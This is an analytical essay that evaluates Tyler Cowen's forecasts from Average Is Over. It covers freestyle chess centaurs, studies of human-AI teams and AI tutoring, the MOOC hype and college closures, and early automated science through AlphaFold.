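By 2013, an ordinary laptop could run a chess program that would beat the world champion. In 1997, that had taken IBM's purpose-built Deep Blue. Cowen wanted to know what a person could still add to such a program. Freestyle chess, in which players may consult programs during the game, seemed to provide an answer, and a good part of *Average Is Over* is about it.

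### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during the game, including several programs (or "engines") on several computers. A team of a person and a machine is called a centaur. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters entered the first, but two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it.

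In the final, Cramton, rated 1,685, and Stephen, rated 1,395, beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2,600, according to Cowen's account, quoted on the blog New Savanna. A player rated 200 points above an opponent on chess's Elo scale can expect about 75 percent of the points, so without computers the amateurs would have had almost no chance. They won because they were better at combining the advice of four engines.

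Cowen expected many industries to follow the same path as chess. According to The American Interest, he described a sequence in which the computer at first barely helps a human expert. Experts then improve the machine until they only have to correct its obvious mistakes. Eventually most of them add nothing and lose their jobs, while the few who can still improve on the machine stay. He forecast that incomes would divide through this process. In an August New York Times article, Cowen (2013) listed "people who listen to computers" among those who would prosper.

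### Regan's measurements

Cowen's evidence came from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, an international chess master and a friend of Cowen's since childhood. Regan's first study used the engine Rybka 3 to judge the quality of moves. Many of the freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results in their favor, so in 2013 he repeated the work with another engine, Stockfish 4. He published the second study online as *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

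Regan compared 850 performances by players in the freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. He measured how often each player's moves matched Stockfish's first choice and how much worse they were, on average, than the best moves in Stockfish's evaluation. He calculated this average error both raw and scaled to how lopsided the position was. If teams and engines had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places.

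In the ranking by matching moves, freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than half. The engines did well on those measures because of one set of games from a group that tests engines against each other. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to them.

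The matching result also has a weakness, because a team that found a better move than Stockfish's would count as having missed, and Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move. Regan thought that a judge weaker than the players could still rank them over many moves, much as someone could use a net to compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most slipped through. Cowen wrote in the book that no machine could readily evaluate the best freestyle games. If he was right, machine rankings were poor evidence for his claim.

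The study provides evidence that humans contributed in 2005 to 2008, but the evidence points to a smaller and less certain contribution than readers of *Average Is Over* would have expected.

### When people stopped helping

Cowen had warned in the book that engines might soon be too good for a person to improve on. Two months after it came out, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he reported a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts who suspected that this had already happened in 90-minute games. They thought people still helped in games played at a day per move.

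He listed what a person could do for an engine: steer its search toward promising moves, manage its clock, set traps for the opponent's engine in the opening, and notice where different engines disagreed and make them look deeper. He expected the last of these to survive longest.

In the next large tournament, 30 invited players could choose in every round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had White, which moves first, in 54 of those 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 percent. A player rated 30 points above an opponent would expect roughly that score, and with so few decisive games the centaurs' lead could be luck. Against the strongest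 private engine, which ran on very powerful hardware, they only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

One game shows what people could still contribute and how they could fail to do so. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but the win required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the position as a draw, and he trusted them. His opponent, who was using a different engine, Komodo, saw the winning move on his own screen while Günes was thinking and told him after the game. In Nickel's later test, another leading engine took 80 minutes to rate the check as even slightly better for Black.

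By 2017 the centaurs' advantage had disappeared. A participant in that year's $20,000 event, writing as Ozymandias, posted unofficial performance lists on a chess forum in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, two accounts listed as engines had 11.5 points and the best centaurs had 11. Most players had drawn at least 85 percent of their games. The labels were unreliable because some players switched modes and the files didn't record it, and Ozymandias thought the leading engine had been lucky in its opponents. But the lists contain no evidence that human help improved results. Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful freestyle players, announced afterwards that "Draw death is already here", according to a forum post by OtherVoices in *$20,000 ICUC*.

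People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he won games around 2017 with opening moves he had researched, whose strength engines could not yet detect. After engines began evaluating positions with neural networks, he took the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error.

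The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of its games, 126 were drawn and ten were won, all ten because the former champion A. S. Dronov died during the event (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who got those points shared the title.

In games of an hour or two, people added little to an engine's play by 2014 and nothing measurable by 2017. In correspondence games, with days per move, they stopped making a difference around 2020. The correspondence results are weaker evidence, because no engine competes there without a person, and if perfect play leads to a draw, even a useful partner could not produce a win. Cowen's claim that a person and a machine beat a machine alone was correct for 2005 to 2008 but nearly out of date when he published it, though he correctly warned that the advantage might end soon.

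### Human and AI teams outside chess

Cowen also applied the warning to jobs. In his 2013 post, he imagined someone who trains to help a computer read medical scans, adds value for thirteen years, and then one day adds none.

The best early evidence on such teams is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments with 370 results. They put all the results on a common scale, Hedges' g:

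g ≈ (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of scores

Teams of people and AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points lower than the better partner alone.

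The average combines gains and losses. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was. A person who knows more than the machine can tell when to ignore it, while one who knows less overrules good advice and accepts bad advice, as happened in chess. Teams also tended to do worse than the better partner on decisions, such as classifying an image, and better when creating something, such as a text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the review found no overall loss in its most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023.

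That might have been a sign that generative AI made a better partner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with a review, conducted and kept up to date by AI agents, that covers only experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people working alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the one from the earlier review, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but generative AI has not eliminated it.

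Only 171 of the results include the comparison with AI alone. The benchmark also puts teams at a disadvantage because it compares them with whichever partner scored better, and some of that partner's lead will be luck. An employer has to choose between them before seeing the scores. On the other hand, the review includes only published, peer-reviewed experiments, so many tested models much weaker than today's. Stronger models should make it harder for a person to improve on the AI.

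A defender of Cowen could reply that he was writing about people who are good at working with machines, and that few of the participants had been selected for that. Vaccaro and colleagues did find that paid online participants benefited less than others. They also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Freestyle chess allowed little of that, since both partners worked on the same move.

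### Who gains from AI assistance

Cowen's forecast about pay depends on which workers gain the most. In the best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI system that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The system had been trained on the company's conversations, including those of its best agents, so beginners received suggestions based on what the best agents already did.

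Other early trials also found that weaker performers gained more. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with below-average scores improved by 43 percent and the rest by 17 percent. But on a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

Results vary more when workers have to judge the advice themselves. In a trial by Otis and colleagues (2023), an AI adviser helped Kenyan entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly, apparently because the two groups asked for help with different problems. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied code published on GitHub and found that less experienced programmers used AI more, but only experienced ones became measurably more productive. The study was observational, and programmers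 who publish more code are not necessarily doing more useful work. But in a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, which have since been replaced by much better ones.

None of these trials measured quite what Cowen had in mind, because they sorted people by how good they were at the job without AI. Cramton and Stephen were poor chess players but very good at using engines. Job advertisements come closer to measuring that kind of skill. The consultancy PwC calculated in 2025 that advertisements asking for AI skills offered 56 percent more pay than others for the same occupation. That fits the forecast, although employers may ask for AI skills more often when hiring for senior posts.

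Helping novices at a task also does not mean that firms will hire more of them. The support agents all had jobs already, and the payroll data show employers hiring fewer young people in the most exposed occupations. It is still unclear whether Cowen was right that pay would go to people who work well with machines. The early trials are evidence against his forecast, and the studies of programmers and job advertisements are modest evidence for it.

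### Where the comparison breaks down

One important similarity between chess and later office work is that, as engines improved, players moved from finding moves to choosing between the engines' suggestions. Programmers and translators who use AI now work in much the same way.

But chess has fixed rules, a finite number of possible games, and an undisputed score at the end of each one. An engine can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. A manager deciding whether to close a branch gets one attempt, and may never learn whether it was the right choice. New Savanna argued in 2019 that most work is open-ended in this way, and that Cowen was therefore generalizing too much from chess. The post's main example, that computers were far from understanding language, is now out of date, but its general point is still sound. It suggests that people should remain useful for longer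 in jobs where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

Freestyle chess also has no customers. A patient may want a doctor to explain the diagnosis, and a client may want somebody to blame. Even in chess, spectators still follow Magnus Carlsen, who was the only person rated above 2,800, though engines are rated above 3,500, according to Regan's 2023 slides, *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. The centaurs played better chess than any grandmaster but never drew much of an audience. A person will stop adding value much sooner for an employer who cares only about the quality of the output than for one whose customers want to deal with a person.

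### Cheating

The eighth item on Cowen's 2023 list is that cheating with AI would become a major issue, "starting with cheating in chess", and that Regan's work would turn out to be significant. The chess part was hardly a forecast in 2013, because Regan had been working on detection since 2006, when one side in the world championship match accused the other of consulting an engine in the bathroom. By 2013 he was seeing about one case a month, according to Goldowsky's 2014 profile, *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*.

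Counting how often a player agrees with an engine proves little, because strong players find many of the same moves. Regan (2014), in *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, gives the example of Paul Morphy, whose moves in some casual games of 1858 matched an engine's 67.8 percent of the time. Regan therefore has an engine evaluate every legal move in each position, then estimates how likely a player with a given rating would be to choose each one. This gives an expected score for the whole set of games, which he compares with the actual one:

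z = (actual score − expected score) / standard deviation

An honest player would reach a z of 3 by chance about once in 740 performances, so a tournament with a thousand honest players will probably produce one. Regan proposed treating only a z above 5 as sufficient evidence of cheating on its own. Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated barely 2,200 who beat four grandmasters in one tournament, had a z of 5.09, which would happen by chance less than once in five million honest performances. He had also refused to let officials inspect his shoes. According to Oxera's *Computer move?*, the international chess federation, FIDE, set up an anti-cheating committee in 2013 and uses Regan's method.

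The method is weakest against players who cheat sparingly. In Marginal Revolution's *AI and the new world of cheating* (2022), Cowen predicted that most cheating would be "modest and marginal", with players consulting an engine for only a few moves per game. A strong player may need no more help than that, and a few moves barely change z.

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann, withdrew from the tournament and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated in online games as a younger teenager, and the website Chess.com concluded that he had probably done so in more than 100. Regan found no sign of cheating in Niemann's recent in-person games, and nobody has shown that he cheated against Carlsen, though statistics could not rule it out. Niemann sued for $100 million, a judge dismissed the case, and the parties settled in August 2023. FIDE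 later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

Cheating with AI has become a major problem in education, as Cowen expected. The Guardian (2025) found almost 7,000 proven cases at British universities in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The true number is surely far higher. When Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written exam answers at the University of Reading, markers missed 94 percent of them and on average gave them better grades than real students' work.

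Regan's approach doesn't work for essays, because no engine can rank every possible sentence and students have no rating that predicts how well they will write. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it. In the company's tests, it had caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Cowen's forecast was right about cheating and about Regan's importance within chess. Schools still have no equivalent of Regan's test, and many have gone back to exams on paper.

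## Online education: forecasts, trials and enrolment

Around 2012, several forecasters expected recorded lectures to put many colleges out of business, mainly because of Thrun's free Stanford course on artificial intelligence. He announced it in a single email, and 160,000 people enrolled, according to Zimmerman (2012). Other professors soon offered similar courses, which became known as MOOCs, for "massive open online courses". In 2012 two other Stanford professors founded Coursera, a rival to Thrun's Udacity, and Harvard and MIT set up the nonprofit edX.

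That year Thrun told *Wired* that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them. He thought job applicants would be touting their Udacity degrees within ten years. An essay in *The American Interest* (2013) predicted that half of America's 4,500 colleges would close within fifty years and that Harvard would enroll ten million students within ten years. Christensen said in 2013 that half of US universities might be bankrupt in fifteen years.

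Cowen was more careful: he expected very good free courses but left open how many people would want them. In Marginal Revolution's *The future of work* (2011), he predicted a mixture of top professors teaching online and "motivational coaches" working with students in person. He also had a stake, since he and his colleague Alex Tabarrok launched their own online economics courses in 2012.

### Half of high-school courses by 2019

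Christensen had made a more exact forecast before there were any MOOCs. *Disrupting Class* (2008), which he wrote with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson, predicted that about half of all high-school courses would be online by 2019. Their Education Next article *How Do We Transform Our Schools?* based this forecast on Christensen's theory that a new product first wins people who would otherwise have nothing. Sony sold its tinny transistor radios to teenagers who couldn't afford a tabletop set, and by the late 1960s transistors had improved enough to ruin the makers of vacuum tubes. Online courses would likewise start with students whose schools offered no advanced classes or no chance to retake a failed course.

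New products usually replace old ones along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last customers switch. To find the date of the quick part, Christensen and his co-authors divided the new product's market share by the old one's and plotted the ratio on a logarithmic scale. This turns an S-curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler:

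ln(online share / classroom share) = a + b × year

The forecast used data for 2000 to 2007, when online enrolments grew from 45,000 to about a million and reached 1 percent of all courses. The ratio of online to other courses was 1 to 99 in 2007, and it had to grow by 47 percent a year to reach 1 to 1 by 2019. Enrolments had been growing by 56 percent a year, so the forecast allowed for slightly slower growth. A straight-line projection of the same data would have given less than 3 percent by 2019. Christensen was not committed to the exact year. "Who knows if it is 2019, 2017, or 2020," he said (Trotter, 2008, *Online Education Cast as ‘Disruptive Innovation’*).

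The method is weak early in the curve, when the online share is tiny. The ratio is then almost equal to the share, so anything that grows by a steady percentage falls on a straight line. With only eight years of rough estimates, a product that will level off at 5 percent of the market looks much like one that will take over. The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. At 30 percent a year instead of 47, online courses would have reached half in about 2025.

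Zucker (2008), in *Lost in Cyberspace*, pointed out a more practical problem. Live teachers taught almost all online high-school courses, so the courses cost about as much as ordinary ones. Florida paid its virtual school 11 percent more per enrolment. If half of all courses had gone online in that form, half of all high-school teachers would have had to teach over the internet. The economic argument depended on cheap courses taught by software, which barely existed.

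*Is K-12 public education being disrupted?* (Reilly, 2017) reports that growth in statewide virtual schools and full-time online programs slowed from about 2011. By 2013 more than three-quarters of school districts offered at least one online or partly online course, but few students took one. Districts mostly added digital material to ordinary classes, with the teacher still in the room. In Christensen's theory this is called "cramming" a new technology into the old way of working, but he had not forecast that it would prevail. Reilly thought the theory fitted public schools badly because they have no shareholders or profits and don't respond to competition as companies do.

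The exact share of courses that were online in 2019 is unknown. Horn (2019), in *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning*, noted that researchers had stopped collecting the data series behind the forecast in 2007. He cited a survey in which 58 percent of teachers used educational technology on most days, but conceded that this hardly confirmed the forecast. The forecast had also become easier to satisfy by then. Courses "delivered online" had become courses online "in one way or another", and in a later article from the Christensen Institute, which promotes Clayton Christensen's ideas, the courses only had to involve online delivery.

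Federal figures are enough to show that the original forecast was wrong. In 2017–18, only about a fifth of public schools, including elementary schools, offered any course entirely online. Nearly every American high school was teaching remotely in April 2020, only months after the target date, but this was because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and schools returned to their classrooms as soon as they could.

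### The trials

Good evidence on online college teaching was available early. In the autumn of 2011 William Bowen, a former president of Princeton, and three colleagues ran a randomized trial at six public university campuses. They assigned 605 students either to an ordinary introductory statistics course, with three or four hours of class a week, or to a version in which students learned mostly from software and met an instructor for one hour a week. Pass rates, final exam marks and scores on a standard statistics test did not differ significantly between the groups, and the software group spent about a quarter less time on the course. Bowen's team estimated that colleges could save 19 to 57 percent of what they paid instructors for such courses.

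The trial was well designed, but about four in five of the students approached did not take part. It also tested a course with a weekly class for students already at a university, so it is weak evidence about people outside a university who watch lectures alone. Bowen warned, in an article for the university technology association EDUCAUSE, against looking for a single overall account of online learning when the groups of students were so different.

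Pass rates in a pilot at San Jose State University depended heavily on who enrolled. In January 2013 the university and Udacity began offering three online mathematics and statistics courses for credit at $150 each. The pass rate was at most 51 percent in each online course and at least 74 percent in each classroom version. The online students included high-school pupils and people who had already failed remedial mathematics, so the comparison was unfair to Udacity. The university suspended the project in July. Pass rates that summer rose above 70 percent in algebra and statistics, but about half of the summer students already had a college degree.

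In November Thrun told the magazine *Fast Company* that Udacity had "a lousy product". He turned the company toward job training, and later told Fortune (2016) that traditional college would continue.

### Who signed up and who finished

About 23,000 of Thrun's 160,000 students completed the 2011 course, or 14 percent. Later courses did worse. *The Year of the MOOC* (2012), a review by the education writer Audrey Watters, follows students through the first course from MITx, the MIT project that became part of edX:

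| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Signed up | more than 150,000 |
| Looked at the first problem set | 69,221 |
| Earned at least one point on it | 26,349 |
| Passed the midterm | 9,318 |
| Received a certificate | 7,157 |

More than half of the people who signed up left before the first homework, but signing up was free and took seconds, and many only wanted to look around.

The fullest count is a 2019 analysis by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente of MIT, which covered every MIT and Harvard course on edX from 2012 to 2018, with 12.7 million registrations by 5.6 million people. About half of those who registered never opened the course. Only about 3 percent completed in 2017–18, and completion had not improved in six years of work on the problem. Most learners never came back after their first year. However, nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate finished.

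Online courses also mostly drew people other than the students colleges feared losing. Levin (2024), in *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education*, reports a 2015 survey in which only 11 percent of Coursera's learners were under 22. At the end of 2022, only 21 percent of its learners lived in North America. Levin, a former president of Yale who ran Coursera from 2014 to 2017, regards the spread of courses to people outside universities as a revolution. He may be right, but Thrun and Christensen forecast a different one.

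### Certificates, degrees and the companies

Free courses brought in very little money. In 2016 Higher Education Strategy Associates' *MOOCs at Five* estimated that at most 3 percent of users paid for a certificate. At $50 per certificate and 35 million enrolments, the whole industry would have earned no more than $52.5 million over five years, while a single course cost $50,000 to $250,000 to make. Once Coursera began charging, courses in business, technology and data science produced more than 80 percent of its revenue. Udacity sold "nanodegrees", short programs in technical skills, mostly to young professionals who already had jobs.

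The best case for online degrees is Georgia Tech's master's in computer science. Udacity, a partner in the program, advertised a price of $6,600 when the campus version cost $45,000. The program opened in January 2014 and had more than 10,000 graduates within about ten years. To find out whether it was taking students from other universities, Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais compared applicants just above and just below the undergraduate grade average that the university used as a cutoff in the first round of admissions. Those just below rarely enrolled anywhere else, so the program had mostly added students rather than taking them from other universities. The economists estimated that it would raise the number of Americans earning computer science master's degrees by about 7 percent a year.

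Christensen's theory says disruption starts this way, with customers who would otherwise have had nothing. The next step in his theory, in which the newcomer improves and takes the established sellers' customers, has not happened. Campus master's programs in computer science kept growing alongside the cheap online one.

The course companies have done worse than the colleges. The consultancy Accenture bought Udacity in 2024. The education company 2U paid $800 million for edX in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. It emerged two months later under the control of its lenders. Coursera, which went public in 2021, had 168 million registered learners at the end of 2024 and revenue of $695 million that year, or about $4 per learner. In December 2025 it agreed to merge with Udemy, a marketplace where almost anyone can sell a course.

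Thrun's forecast about job applicants was partly right. People list online certificates on their résumés, and Levin cites a survey in which 86 percent of employers said such credentials strengthen an application. But the certificates mostly supplement a degree rather than replace it. The forecast of ten institutions runs until 2062, and nothing so far suggests it will come true.

### Enrolment and closures

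Ordinary colleges accounted for most of the growth in online education. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, about 26 percent of American college students took at least one online course in the fall of 2012, and 37 percent did in 2019. The pandemic pushed the figure to nearly three-quarters in 2020. By the fall of 2022 it had fallen to 54 percent, about 12 points above the 2012–2019 trend. The share of students who took all their courses online was 13 percent in 2012, 18 percent in 2019 and 26 percent in 2022.

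Cowen said in 2011 that online education would "move from the add-on to the centerpiece". This forecast was partly right, and more accurate than any of the bolder ones. Online courses are now a normal part of college, but most students still take some or all of their courses in a classroom.

Christensen gave several versions of his forecast about closures. In one, he predicted "wholesale bankruptcies" within a decade. The EvoLLLution's *The Profit Prophet* quotes the best-known version, from 2013.

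| Year | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | As many as half of private nonprofit colleges will close | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong |
| 2012 | "Wholesale bankruptcies" among standard universities | 2022 | Wrong |
| 2013 | Half of US universities may be bankrupt | 2028 | Still open, but out of reach |
| 2013 | Hundreds of universities bankrupt | 2023 | Wrong |
| 2013, with Horn | The bottom quarter of every tier will close or merge | 2023 to 2028 | Still open, but far behind |

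The forecasts that colleges would go bankrupt are almost impossible to fulfill literally, because an American college that files for bankruptcy loses access to federal student aid. Closures and mergers are a fairer test, but the result depends on which colleges are counted. Horn (2018), in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*, listed about 7,000 institutions eligible for federal aid, 4,600 that grant degrees, and 2,300 four-year public and nonprofit colleges.

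The last group fits best because Christensen was writing about traditional universities. Half of it is 1,150 colleges and a quarter is 575. From 2004 to 2014, about five a year closed and two or three merged. The pace has picked up, and education journalists have counted well over a hundred closures and mergers since 2016, including those of two-year colleges. Even several hundred more would leave the total below a quarter.

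The total number of degree-granting colleges fell by roughly a sixth in the decade after 2012, from about 4,700 to about 3,900, which gives Christensen's forecast a little support. Nearly all the loss was among for-profit colleges, many of which closed after the government restricted their access to student aid. Several of those had been early to teach online, so their failure is poor evidence that online teaching was destroying other colleges.

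Christensen's defenders can point out that about $76 billion in federal pandemic aid surely kept some colleges open, and that the worst is still to come because the number of 18-year-olds has started to decline. Researchers working with the Philadelphia Fed estimated in 2024 that a sudden 15 percent fall in enrolment could add as many as 80 closures a year. But closures caused by a shortage of teenagers would not be the result of online competition, though Horn says that weak finances were always part of the argument.

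On the blog site Econlib (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan offered to bet Christensen $100 at even odds that at least 190 of the country's 200 top-ranked national universities would still be in business at the start of 2023. He would have won easily, but the bet was safer than it looked because it covered only strong universities, where Christensen expected the least trouble.

### What colleges sell

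The forecasters made the common mistake of taking a demonstration for adoption. They treated 160,000 sign-ups as a measure of demand, but signing up was free and reflected only curiosity. The number of people willing to pay a $150 fee, meet weekly deadlines or take a final exam would have been better evidence. Others made the same mistake. In 2010 the education investor Tom Vander Ark predicted that cheap alternatives would displace much of the weakest third of higher education within ten years. In *The Pivot to Digital Learning* (2012), he marked this prediction as coming true because MOOCs "went mainstream in 2012".

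Earlier attempts at distance and online teaching would have helped the forecasters. Britain's Open University had been broadcasting courses since 1971, and MIT had been putting its course materials online free since the early 2000s, but neither had drawn away most of another university's students. Columbia and a joint venture of Oxford, Stanford and Yale had both tried selling online courses from around 2000 and later given up.

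The deeper mistake was about what students pay for. The writer Clay Shirky compared the MOOC to the MP3 and Udacity to Napster, the file-sharing service that badly damaged the record business. But an MP3 of a song is the whole product or nearly so, while a lecture is one of the cheaper parts of college. Colleges also select their students, certify that they finished something hard, and put them among people their age for several years. Caplan thought employers value a degree largely as a sign of ability and conformity, and that someone who skipped college for online courses would look like a nonconformist. Higher Education Strategy Associates argued similarly that higher education is a market in prestige, and that top universities would never give real credit to everyone online.

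During the pandemic, colleges taught mostly online in the fall of 2020 at close to the usual price, and the number of new first-year students fell by 13 percent. Students sued hundreds of colleges for refunds. The drop and the lawsuits suggest that people were paying for more than lectures. However, the drop was steepest at community colleges, where few students live on campus, and many of those who stayed away had lost income or had children at home.

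Georgia Tech's online degree also fits this pattern. It has admission standards, hard exams and the same diploma as the campus degree, but it doesn't offer the company of other students on campus. It drew its students from working adults, most of whom presumably already had enough social contact.

### Teachers as coaches

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen expected machines to take over explaining and grading, and professors to become something like athletics coaches. Marginal Revolution's *Arnold Kling reviews Average is Over* (2013) quotes a summary in which the human's main role is "motivation, coaching, and inspiration". Millions of people stopped watching MOOCs with excellent explanations, which supports his view that students need motivation.

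Unlike recorded lectures, however, language models can answer questions. In a trial that Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published in 2025, 194 physics students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class from experienced instructors, with the order reversed for half of them. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. The comparison was demanding because the class was well taught and built around group problem-solving. But the trial covered only two lessons, the students were all at Harvard, and the instructors had carefully scripted the tutor.

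Ordinary chatbots can harm learning. In a study also published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with a plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores much more but did not change exam scores.

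Trials with adult supervision have gone better. In an after-school program in Nigeria, teachers guided students through sessions with a chatbot for six weeks, and the World Bank measured gains of about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. At five British secondary schools, a Google model drafted messages to students, and human tutors checked each one before it was sent. The tutors approved about three-quarters with little or no editing, and the students did slightly better on the next topic than those taught by human tutors without the model.

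These results support Cowen's division of labor, but software is also doing some of the work he assigned to human coaches. The Harvard students said they felt more motivated with the AI tutor than in class. Deciding what a student should try next is also a large part of a coach's work, and a five-month trial in Taipei, reported in 2026, tested software that did this for high-school students learning to program. All the students had an AI tutor, and those for whom software also chose the next problem, based on how they were doing, scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

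The researcher Laurence Holt found in 2024 that in studies of popular mathematics programs, only about 5 percent of students used the software as much as its makers recommended. That is similar to the completion rate of a MOOC, and the gains that the makers advertised came from those students. A few institutions have reorganized teaching as Cowen described. Western Governors University, an online nonprofit that Christensen admired, employs mentors who call students regularly and separate staff who grade. Alpha School, a small chain of private schools, uses software to teach the academic subjects for about two hours a day and calls its adults "guides". It charges $40,000 a year or more at many of its campuses, and nobody has yet run an independent trial of it.

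Most teachers still explain, set and mark the work themselves. Cowen was right about what machines would be able to do, and partly right about who would still be needed. He gave no date for the change in teachers' jobs, and it had not happened within ten years.

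## Forecasts that machines would do science

Cowen expected machines to do research as well as explain it to students. This idea had some support by 2013, because two machines had already found scientific results with little human help. The journal *Science* published reports on both in the same issue in April 2009.

### The prototypes

Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a robot named Adam to study baker's yeast. It looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which yeast evidently has but whose genes are unknown. Adam's software held a logical model of the yeast cell's chemistry. To form a hypothesis, it looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other species and searched for yeast genes with similar sequences. It then used the model to design a test. If the hypothesis was right, a yeast strain without that gene should respond differently to certain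 nutrients. Adam took strains from a freezer, grew them with and without the nutrients, and measured their growth to judge the hypothesis.

Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team then checked one enzyme by hand and confirmed the three genes Adam had proposed for it. These discoveries were real but small, and Adam could make them only because its builders had supplied the model and because a single kind of experiment could test all its hypotheses.

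Eureqa, a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University, searched for equations that fit data. It started with random formulas made of simple parts such as sums, products and sines, scored each against the data, and altered and combined the best to make the next batch. From recordings of a swinging double pendulum, it found a formula for the pendulum's energy, although nobody had programmed any physics into it.

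The hard part was the scoring. Schmidt and Lipson wanted formulas whose value stays constant as things move, as energy does, but many useless formulas stay constant too. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 whatever x is. So they tested whether a formula *f* correctly predicted how two measured quantities, x and y, change relative to each other:

dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x)

Both derivatives of the useless formula are zero, so it predicts nothing and scores badly. The program produced a short list of formulas, from simple and rough to complicated and accurate, and a person decided which of them meant something. Physicists had already known the laws on that list for more than two centuries.

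In "Machine Science", a 2010 essay in *Science*, James Evans and Andrey Rzhetsky of the University of Chicago argued that computers could soon generate useful hypotheses by combining facts from far more papers than anyone can read. The classic example dates from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson guessed that fish oil would help these patients, and a later trial supported him.

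In a 2023 list on Marginal Revolution, Cowen restated his forecasts about science as four claims: intelligent machines would "soon" become effective producers of science, people would not be able to follow how the machines reached their results, amateur science would revive with the help of AI, and machine learning would take over economic research. Only the first claim gives any indication of timing, and by September 2023 ten years had passed since the book was published.

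### From proteins to proofs

For most of that decade the first claim looked wrong. Schmidt's company sold Eureqa to businesses for data analysis, and few laboratories copied Adam. The first result to clearly fit Cowen's description was AlphaFold 2, which the London company DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020.

A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already found. The program also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions on the chain that tend to change together over evolution probably touch when the chain folds. In the 2020 CASP prediction contest, its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions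 for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of its researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Cowen's first claim was partly right after ten years. AI had produced important science by 2023, but mostly in one field. In November 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic laboratory, a more direct successor to Adam, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new.

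The claim became much stronger in 2026 because of mathematics. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) could still describe AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to some of the hundreds of questions left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Within four months, AI had helped settle several much more famous problems.

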